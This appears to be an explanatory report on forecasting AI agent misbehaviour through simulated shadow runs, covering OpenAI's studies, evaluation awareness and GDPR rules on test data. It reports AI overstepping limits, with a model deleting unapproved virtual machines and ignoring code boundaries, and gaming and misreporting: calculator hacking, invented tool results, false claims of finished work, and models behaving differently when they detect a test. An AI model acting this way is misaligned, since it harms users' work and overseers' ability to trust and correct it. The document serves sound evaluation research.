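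A simple model makes the scores easier to compare. If the judge recognises the fake in a share $d$ of pairs and guesses in the rest, the simulated turn wins with probability

$$w = \frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 1 - 2w$$

| Test | Aids | Judge | Simulated turn wins ($w$) | Fakes recognised ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June paper | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 77% |
| April report | Code and original trajectory | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 5% |
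| June paper | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 1% |
| July report | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |

The April score suggests that the code and the original trajectory account for most of the improvement, but this is only a rough hint because the prompts for the simulator and the judge may have changed between the two tests. If it holds, a company could start with those two aids, which it can get from its own records with little extra work, and connect read-only services later.

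The stronger judge probably contributed to the drop to 42% in July, but the agent and the conversations were also different. Parity with one judge does not guarantee parity with another. A company that relies on such a score would have to measure it again whenever it changes the agent, since a more capable agent may also be better at noticing a false result.

### What a score near 50% can hide

The score is an average over all runs. If a simulator is perfect in 99% of cases and is detected every time in the other 1%, the simulated turn wins $0.99 \times 50\% = 49.5\%$ of the time, which is the published figure. Severe misbehaviour is much rarer than 1%. In the April tests, about 0.01% of simulated turns contained an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The simulator could fail on all of those turns without visibly changing the score. Those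 are also likely to be the turns in which the agent has departed from the original trajectory, so the simulator has the least information to work from.

The judge is the same model as the simulator, so the two may share mistaken ideas about what a tool returns. The researchers also used agents to rewrite the prompts of both over eight rounds, improving the simulator's score and then sharpening the judge. Sharpening the judge makes the test harder, but the simulator's prompt was still tuned against this particular judge. The judge also compared turns by different agents, since GPT-5.4 wrote the real one and GPT-5.5 the simulated one. Its choice could therefore reflect how the agents write and work as well as differences in the tool results.

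The researchers used only trajectories for which they had the complete state of the code, so the sample was not a random selection of OpenAI employees' Codex use. Sessions that depend mainly on outside systems, such as fixing a problem on a running server, may be harder to simulate. A refund agent's work is more like those sessions than like editing files.

Only the last turn in the test was new, so the test doesn't show whether a simulator that stays consistent for one turn would contradict itself over a week of correspondence with a customer. It also leaves out the customer's reaction to what the new agent did.

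### Looking real and being right

A judge that reads a tool result can notice a strange format or a contradiction with an earlier result, but it can't notice that a plausible result is false. For example, an agent may try to upload its changes to a shared repository after a colleague has changed the same branch. The real server would reject the upload, but if the simulator returns an ordinary confirmation, the judge has no reason to object and the agent never has to deal with the conflict.

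Two projects test for correctness instead. *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses 50 recorded exchanges, half of them failures, with 14 tools from Lark, an office-software suite. It reconstructs the state that existed before each call, loads it into simulated tools written as ordinary programs, and compares their answers with the recorded ones. The simpler method it uses for comparison tends to produce generic error messages where the real server returns a specific code, and an agent can often tell from a specific error what to correct. *EnvSimBench* (2026) has language models simulate an environment and checks each step against a result computed by a program, so a convincing wrong answer counts as wrong. A shop could use either idea on a small scale by taking calls whose real results it knows and checking whether the simulator gets the amounts, statuses and refusals right.

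OpenAI's second check measured the agent's behavior. Researchers had GPT-5.4 redo turns from its own trajectories and compared how often it misbehaved in the simulation and in the original work. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, describes the rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other. If the simulated tools had regularly distorted the agent's behavior, the rates should have differed. This is better evidence than a judge's impression, though matching totals could still hide errors that cancel out.

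In the same simulator, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, nearly always in minor ways. It acted as if existing work were its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. A company could use a simulator in the same way to choose between two versions of an agent. A simulator flaw that affects both versions equally matters less for the comparison than for the absolute rates of misbehavior.

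OpenAI predicted from the simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real sessions. In one of those sessions, a user had allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. No real work would have been lost in a simulation, but the simulator would have had to invent what the agent found on machines that the original trajectory may never have mentioned.

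OpenAI's own monitor produced both results in this comparison, and the forecast was only for the direction and rough size of a change, not an exact rate. Even so, it is the best published sign that a side-effect-free coding environment can predict harm in a real one.

### The chat study and its largest error

The larger study, on ChatGPT, covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to false claims about finished work. It did not use the coding test's tool simulator, but the researchers worked out how much of the forecasting error came from the environment.

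The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so an actual rate of 10 in 100,000 turns might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as with the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories.

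The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model does a sum with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The table sets it beside another misbehaviour that involves tools, with rates per 100,000 turns:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools, such as inventing a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

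The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall steeply, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. It predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. A simulated environment can be very accurate for one behaviour and very inaccurate for another that sounds similar, and it was not possible to tell from the forecasts alone which one was accurate.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran two comparisons:

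- **The environment.** They had GPT-5.4 redo turns from its own conversations. The model and the users' requests are then the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate comes from the way the test runs.
- **The conversations.** They compared GPT-5.4's behaviour on its own conversations with its behaviour on those of the previous model, GPT-5.2. Here the difference comes from what people were asking.

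The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, these errors don't cleanly measure the harm done by false tool results, because the researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model and the software used in ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference.

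A company that has already deployed an agent can run the first of these comparisons by replaying the agent's past cases in the side-effect-free environment and checking whether the agent does what it did live. If the agent behaves differently, the environment needs work before the company uses it to judge a successor.

The researchers registered their forecasts in March, before GPT-5.4 came out. They replaced them in April, after its release but before looking at the real rates, because they had improved the simulation. After seeing those rates, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, and correcting these made their method look less impressive. It did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, but because of the corrections they do not present this advantage as a confirmed result. In July, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5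 chat forecasts with the real rates, because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime.

Rare failures are beyond the method's reach. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a shop has far fewer cases to replay. If an agent misbehaves in 35 of 100,000 cases, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 replayed complaints is

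$$1 - (1 - 0.00035)^{1000} \approx 30\%$$

A clean run over 1,000 complaints would thus be the likeliest outcome even though the fault is real.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can undermine any trial, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test misleads testers about how it will behave once deployed. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some tests for misaligned behaviour.

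The researchers measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation came from real use or from a test. GPT-5.2 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they searched that reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend). They also searched the reasoning for metagaming, their term for any thinking about how others might check or score the model's work.

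| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Ordinary tests are easy to recognise by their form, such as an exam question or a request to put the answer in a file named "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

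The measurements support the claim that GPT-5.2 suspects a test about as rarely in simulated chats as in real ones. This is weaker than the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested". A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat what a model writes unprompted as a lower bound on its awareness, and its ability to recognise a test when asked as closer to an upper bound.

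These rates come from chats, where most of what the model reads is a real conversation. An agent in a shadow run also works on real requests, so clues that the environment is simulated are more likely to come from the tool results. Details such as a field named "shadow", or the warning about disabled authentication in one of the *ClawsBench* imitations, therefore matter more than they seem to.

### Later tests outside OpenAI

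Outsiders cannot repeat the coding test because its trajectories are private. Two later studies measure realism using other data, and together they suggest how much the real starting point contributes to it.

Ahlqvist and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, used Petri, an open tool for testing models. In Petri, one model invents a whole scenario for the model under test, including the user's messages and the tool results. They asked a copy of the model under test to compare each invented run with a real conversation. The copy judged the invented run more realistic in only 1% to 14% of cases, depending on the model.

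They tried two improvements. In the first, the simulating model wrote several versions of each message or tool result, revised them after criticism from a copy of the model under test, and kept the version that looked most realistic. This raised the score from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. It also used several times as much computing, and the runs strayed further from the situation the test was supposed to create.

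The second improvement gave the model under test the same system prompt, tool definitions and reminders that a real coding program would supply. In coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, while GPT-5.5 still reached only 3%. A company already gets this benefit if its shadow agent uses the live agent's prompt and tool descriptions unchanged.

In contrast, Lim and Neo (2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*) started from real work, as OpenAI had. They cut public coding sessions at a suitable point and had a model continue each one for up to three exchanges, writing both the user's messages and the tool results. A judge then compared 90 of the continued sessions with other real sessions and rated the continued session more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions, which had nothing simulated, and 29% for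 scenarios that Petri built from scratch.

The near-tie between 42% and 43% is weaker support for simulated tool results than it looks, because the judge read the whole session, including the real first part. Lim and Neo found that 92% of the variation in the scores came from differences between sessions, so a continuation's score depends mostly on the session it continues. OpenAI's judge had the harder task of comparing two versions of the last turn, where the shared beginning could not be used to tell them apart.

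The model under test sometimes notices more than the judge does. It said it suspected it was being tested in 5 of Lim and Neo's 900 continued sessions, compared with 1 of 100 unaltered sessions. One of these remarks was about an identifier that the simulating model had made up for a file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Kimi K3, the agent under test, commented that it looked like a "fake mocked value". An invented refund number carries the same risk if it lacks the payment service's usual length and prefix. A database of past calls helps most with this sort of detail.

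### Whose conversations OpenAI replayed

The chat study used conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI took them only from users whose settings let it use their data to improve its models, and software removed account identifiers and identifying information before the tests. The researchers published only totals and statistical comparisons.

The chat test excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, API traffic and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. The chat results therefore cover almost none of the ways a company would run its own agent. The coding test used only sessions from OpenAI's employees, so it included their code and internal documents but no outside customers' sessions.

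Removing personal details can distort a test. In April, OpenAI suspected that its removal software was causing the grader to wrongly flag facts as invented, possibly more often for one model than for the other. If a model mentions a name or number that the software has since deleted, the model may appear to have made it up. A shop that strips names from customer complaints before replaying them could have the same problem when testing its agent.

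Each of the four aids also gives the simulating model more real data. For a refund agent, the database of past calls contains other customers' complaints and payments. If the simulator copies too much from it, it could put one customer's address into another's case, where the agent might repeat it and the log would record it. The shop can limit this risk by replacing the personal details in the database, since the simulator only needs the past calls as examples of what an answer looks like.

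OpenAI also repeated the chat study without private data, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44. That is a moderate loss of accuracy, given that the public conversations were about two years old and came from users of much weaker models. The result applies only to chat, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* leaves open whether public data would work for agents, whose tools and records differ between companies.

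## The Digi judgment: customer data copied for a test

For its chat study, OpenAI replayed only conversations from users whose settings allowed it to improve its models with their data. A shop that tests a refund agent on real complaints rarely has such permission, because its customers wrote in for a refund. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) determines whether the shop may use their data for a test without it, and for how long. The EU's Court of Justice answered both questions for a copied customer database in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). The case did not involve AI, but many shadow runs need the same kind of copy.

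### A repair that left a copy behind

Digi sells internet and television services in Hungary. In April 2018, after a server fault, it created a test database and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into it. It repaired the fault but did not delete the copy.

According to Hungary's data-protection authority (NAIH, 2020), the copy contained names, mothers' names, dates and places of birth, addresses, identity-card numbers, phone numbers, bank account numbers and contract details. Digi had not encrypted the data.

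On 23 September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, told Digi that the personal data of around 322,000 people were accessible, and sent one row of the test database as proof. The hacker had got in through a flaw in the software behind Digi's public website. The flaw had been publicly known for more than nine years, but Digi had not installed the free fix because it was not part of the official updates. Digi regularly scanned its systems for such flaws, but not this website. It installed the fix, deleted the test database and reported the breach to NAIH two days after learning of it.

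NAIH fined Digi 100 million forints, about 248,000 euros. *Record breaking GDPR fine imposed in Hungary*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives this as about 0.2% of the company's annual turnover. NAIH found that Digi had protected the data badly and had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose. Digi made the copy shortly before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, but NAIH applied the law because Digi was still storing the data after that date.

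Digi also struggled to explain why the copy existed. The logs from the time were gone, so it relied on a tester's email. It supposed that somebody had loaded the data to keep subscriber records available during the fault. This matters because the GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it keeps personal data only as long as it needs it.

### Whether a test fits the original purpose

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Digi had collected its customers' data to conclude and carry out their contracts. It argued that the copy had the same purpose, because it kept the data available until staff had corrected the errors. NAIH argued that testing and repair were a separate purpose. The Budapest court hearing Digi's appeal asked the CJEU how to interpret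 the rule.

The CJEU held that copying data into a new database counts as further processing, even if the same company does it. If the new purpose differs from the original one, and neither the customer's consent nor a specific law covers it, the company has to check whether the two are compatible. Article 6(4) of the GDPR gives five criteria for this, and the list is not exhaustive. The CJEU assessed them on the facts it had received from Budapest:

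| Criterion | Assessment for Digi |
|---|---|
| The link between the original purpose and the new one | There was a specific link, because errors in the subscriber database can harm the service that customers have a contract for |
| The context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned | The test did not go against what customers could legitimately expect |
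| The nature of the data, for example whether they concern health or criminal convictions | Nothing in the file showed that they were sensitive |
| The possible consequences for the people concerned | Nothing in the file showed that the copying itself had harmed them |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonyms | Nothing in the file showed that they were missing |

The last row is surprising, since NAIH had found that the data were unencrypted. The CJEU interprets EU law on the facts the national court gives it, and it left the last three points for the Budapest court to verify. In general, it held that purpose limitation does not forbid a company to store customer data in a database for testing and correcting errors, provided that this is compatible with the reason the company collected the data.

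### How long the copy may stay

A company must also comply with the separate principle of storage limitation, which allows it to keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. The CJEU held that Digi could not keep the test database for longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi's explanation that it had failed to delete the copy through an oversight was irrelevant.

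NAIH had decided that the purpose ended when Digi repaired the fault. It added that a company may keep data for longer only if the data is anonymised so that nobody can identify the people in it.

*GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, an account of what followed by the Budapest lawyer Halász, reports that in March 2023 the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage limitation. Hungary's supreme court declined to hear a further appeal. In June 2023 NAIH set a new fine of 80 million forints, only a fifth less than the original. Its reasons included the forgotten copy, the old website flaw, and the lack of security scans and encryption.

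According to Halász, the Budapest court also considered that meeting just one of the five criteria may be enough. A company would be unwise to rely on this, because the CJEU told national courts to consider the criteria together with all the circumstances of the case, and another country's court may weigh them more strictly.

### The Norwegian fine

The CJEU was not asked whether Digi needed to copy the data of a third of its private customers to repair a server fault. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR, and its data-protection authority did consider the amount of data in a similar case. EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), the authority's press release republished by the European Data Protection Board, describes the case.

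The Norwegian Confederation of Sport was testing how to move a database from its own servers to the cloud. An error in the test left the data of 3.2 million people openly accessible on the internet for 87 days, until the national cyber security centre warned the confederation. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth and sports associations. About 15% of the people (486,447) were children aged 3 to 17. The authority knew of no misuse of the data.

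The authority fined the confederation 1.25 million kroner, about 125,000 euros. It had first announced twice that amount but reduced it after considering the confederation's finances. It found that the confederation had started the test without an adequate risk assessment or specific security procedures, and had no legal basis for using the data. The GDPR allows such processing only if it is necessary, and the confederation could have run the test with invented data or far fewer real records. The authority's director recommended fictitious "Donald Duck data" for testing.

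The Digi judgment doesn't give companies general permission to test on a full copy, because a test can fit the original purpose and still use more data than it needs.

### Applying the criteria to a shadow run

The CJEU ruled only on a database for testing and correcting errors. Its reasoning gives a less certain result for the refund agent, and a regulator could reach a different conclusion.

The link between the purpose of collecting the data and the purpose of testing is weaker in a shadow run than in Digi's case. Digi was repairing a service that its customers were paying for, whereas here the clerk already handles the complaint and the test is for a possible replacement. Some link remains, because the agent would do the same work under the same contracts, and an untested agent might refund the wrong person. A shadow run would be much harder to defend if the software vendor also used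 the complaints to improve a product for other companies.

Customers expect the shop's staff to read their complaints but may not expect the shop to send the text to an outside company that runs a language model. The judgment offers little guidance on this because Digi made its copy for its own use. The shop can shape customers' expectations by explaining the test in its privacy notice before the test starts.

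The data may also be more sensitive than a subscriber list. A customer might explain that she returned a parcel late because she was in hospital, and health data is among the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly. The shop cannot know in advance which complaints will contain such details.

The possible consequences for customers count in the shop's favour as long as the isolation works, because the agent's decisions do not reach them. If one email gets through, a customer may be told that she is getting a refund that nobody has issued. The safeguards depend almost entirely on the shop.

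Storage limitation may be the harder rule to follow. Digi's purpose ended when the fault was fixed, but a shadow run has no clear end point unless the shop chooses one, such as the day a reviewer finishes comparing the agent's handling of a case with the clerk's. Many teams will want to keep the trajectories for testing the agent's next version. That is a further purpose, and the shop would need to justify it and set a time limit before the run starts. It should also record why each copy exists, who is responsible for it and when it must be deleted, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the reason later.

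### Following one order through the test

Suppose the shop tests the agent on a branch of its database, intercepts the email and uses a language model hosted by another company. The customer's order is one record in the live database, with her name, address and payments. The agent reads that record at call 1 and again at call 5.

After each call, the application sends the whole conversation back to the model provider. If the agent makes one call at a time and the application doesn't shorten the conversation, the result of call $k$ in a run of $n$ calls appears in

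$$n - k + 1$$

requests. In a run of five calls, the provider therefore receives the result of call 1 five times and the result of call 5 once.

| Place | Appearances of the order | When they disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of the database | 1 | When somebody deletes the branch |
| Requests to the model provider | 6 | Depends on the provider's terms |
| Log of tool results | 2 | When the shop deletes the log |
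| Saved trajectory | 2 | When the shop deletes the trajectory |
| Screens of two reviewers | 2 | When the reviewers close the case |
| Total | 13 | |

If the provider keeps the requests, 11 of the 13 are stored copies. Deleting the branch, which is the step most like deleting Digi's test database, removes one of them. A long run adds more copies. If the agent reads the order at the start of a run of 20 calls, that result appears in 20 requests.

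Other copies are easy to overlook. The shop's routine backups may include the log, and a reviewer may paste a screenshot into a chat to ask a colleague for advice. If the shop deletes the customer from its live database, a branch it made earlier still contains her record. Labelling every copy with the same case number lets staff find them all when they have to delete them.

### Masking names and addresses

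The shop can replace personal details before the agent reads them. This protects every later copy, including those at the model provider, but it can change the agent's decisions.

For example, a customer complains that the shop charged her twice. The database contains two orders for 80 euros on the same day, with different delivery addresses:

| What the agent reads | First order | Second order | Likely decision |
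|---|---|---|---|
| Real addresses | Lindenweg 4 | Lindenweg 14 | Ask the customer if the second order was a gift |
| Every address replaced by the same word | [address] | [address] | Refund the second order as a duplicate |
| A different stand-in for each address | Address 1 | Address 2 | Ask the customer if the second order was a gift |

With the crude mask, reviewers would record a wrong refund that the live agent would probably not have made. Consistent stand-ins avoid this mistake but still remove information. If the shop charges more for delivery to islands, the agent needs the postcode to check the fee. The software could keep the region and hide the street, though every detail it keeps makes the customer easier to recognise.

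Free text is harder to mask than fixed fields. Masking software has to give each name and address in the customer's email the same stand-in as in the database, and it will miss some. Removing personal details can also distort the scoring, as OpenAI suspected when its grader flagged facts as invented.

Reviewers who compare the agent's refund with the clerk's need to know which real order each case refers to, so the shop has to keep a key that links the pseudonyms to the customers. They count as a safeguard under the GDPR's criteria, but as long as the shop can reverse the pseudonyms, it is still storing personal data and the time limit still applies.

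### Invented customers and smaller samples

Invented data remove the problem completely for some tests. The Norwegian confederation wanted to know whether a database would work in the cloud, which doesn't depend on whose names are in it. The shop can use invented customers to check that it intercepts every email, that the branch accepts a refund and that the logs record each call. It should do this before the agent sees a real complaint, because mistakes in the setup are most likely at that stage.

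Invented complaints cannot replace the shadow run, because they contain only the difficulties their writer thought of. Real customers attach the wrong receipt, complain about two orders in one email or give the name of the person who received the gift.

The shop can instead limit the number of real cases. As when checking a clone, 300 randomly chosen cases will probably reveal a fault that affects 1% of complaints, and about 3,000 will probably reveal one that affects 0.1%. The Norwegian authority's reasoning suggests choosing the number based on the faults the shop needs to find, and being able to explain the choice.

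The shop can also copy only the records that belong to those cases. A shop with 300,000 customers that tests 300 complaints would then copy about 0.1% of them. But an agent that searches for other accounts at the same address, perhaps to detect repeated refund claims, would find none. The shop can add related accounts to each case, but somebody has to decide in advance which accounts count as related.

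### Reading live data and deleting early

If the agent reads the live database through a read-only account, the shop doesn't need a test copy like the one Digi forgot to delete. That removes only one of the 13 appearances, because the requests, the log and the trajectory still contain whatever the agent read. It also makes the shadow run less faithful, because the refund agent can't see its own refund at call 5.

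Early deletion doesn't affect the run itself, because the agent has already finished. But if staff disagree about a case after the shop has deleted the trajectory, they can't look at it again or replay it with a new version of the agent.

If the shop handles 20 complaints a day for 50 working days and deletes each case after 10 working days, it holds at most about 200 cases at a time instead of up to 1,000. It can still keep the results it needs for its decision, such as whether the agent's refund matched the clerk's, without the customer's details.

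The deletion should run automatically, because Digi overlooked its test database even though, according to NAIH, it had internal rules on cleaning up data it no longer needed. The shop can set an expiry date when it creates a branch or a log, and have somebody check that the data have been deleted.

### Testing inside the production boundary

NAIH wrote that the testing itself would not have been a problem if Digi's security had matched the risk. For a shadow run, this means giving the test environment the same encryption, access rules and security scans as the live systems.

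Security standards take a similar approach. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, bars real card numbers from test environments unless the company protects those environments as strictly as production systems that handle card data. NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, includes a control under which organisations approve and document the use of live data in test environments and protect those environments at the level the data require. Another control calls for limiting the personal information used in testing. The payment sandbox in the earlier refund example avoids the problem with card numbers because it uses invented ones.

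Running the test next to the live systems usually makes it more realistic, because the agent works with the real data and access rules. It also puts the agent closer to the systems it must not change, so network isolation matters more.

The language model may still run outside the boundary. The shop could run a model on its own servers, which would keep all the customer's data in-house instead of having it appear six times at the provider. But if the shop plans to use a different, hosted model in live operation, the shadow run would not test the agent that goes live. A contract that limits how long the provider keeps the requests would let the shop test the same agent, but the shop would have to trust the provider to delete them.
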